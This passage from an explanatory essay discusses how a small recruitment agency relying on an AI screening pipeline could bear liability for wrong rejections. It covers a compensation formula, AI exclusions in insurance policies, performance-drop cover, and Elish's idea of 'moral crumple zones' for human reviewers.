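Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, examines whether a promise to pay could show customers that a business has competent people behind its AI. Customers can't tell this from the output, but a firm with poor oversight would find the promise expensive to keep. To compensate people fully on average, the promised payment *L* must be at least the loss *v* divided by the probability θ that somebody establishes the failure:

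L ≥ v / θ

If a wrong rejection costs 200 euros and one in 20 is discovered, the agency would have to promise 4,000 euros for each proven error. At 50 errors a month, it would pay two or three claims, about 10,000 euros from a monthly turnover of 25,000. Nobody would believe that promise for long, so this approach suits larger firms or pipelines with far fewer errors.

The lamp shop risks much less. If it wrongly refused 60 refunds of 80 euros in a month, it would owe customers the 4,800 euros it had kept, plus any costs.

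### Insurance

An insurer could pay what the agency can't, and could require sensible oversight before offering cover. Some insurers exclude AI instead. Verisk, which drafts standard wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Under the broadest, a general liability policy doesn't cover injury, property damage or harms such as defamation if they arise out of generative AI. In Bauer's model, a business with such an exclusion has only its own capital to pay claims.

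General liability policies rarely cover a lost job opportunity. The agency would need professional liability cover, or a policy for employment claims that extends to applicants it screens for others. These policies can also exclude AI. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for professional liability and similar policies that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. Under an exclusion that broad, the insurer won't pay whether or not the owner has a reviewer, so the policy gives her no reason to appoint one.

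Specialist policies can reward oversight more directly. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays if an AI tool performs worse than it did initially. For example, it might cover a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Such a policy requires a measured starting point, which the agency could get from its monthly samples. It would not cover a fault that had been there from the beginning.

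Before renewing her insurance, the owner should check the policy for AI exclusions and describe the pipeline accurately to the insurer. If she says that a person reviews each decision when nobody does, the insurer may refuse to pay.

### Whether the owner is in a "moral crumple zone"

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company that built it, much as the crumpling front of a car protects the people inside. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly in confusing conditions. Many accounts emphasized the pilots' mistakes over how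 automation had shaped their task.

The agency's owner doesn't quite fit this description. She chose to run the pipeline without a reviewer, set the cut-off and let the software send emails at any hour. She also receives the savings. Holding her responsible for those choices is ordinary accountability, even though her firm is small.

The idea fits better where she had no control. If the provider replaced the model without notice and the new version misread more CVs, she could not have inspected or refused the change, yet the contract would still leave her with nearly all the cost. She bears some blame because she could have found the fault by sampling, but a cap of 600 euros reflects bargaining power more than who caused the harm.

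A token reviewer with five seconds for each decision would be a much clearer example of a crumple zone. The agency would normally have to pay for her mistakes, but she could lose her job over a rejection she had no time to check. A rule that requires a named reviewer can put someone in this position if it doesn't also require that the reviewer have the means to do the job.
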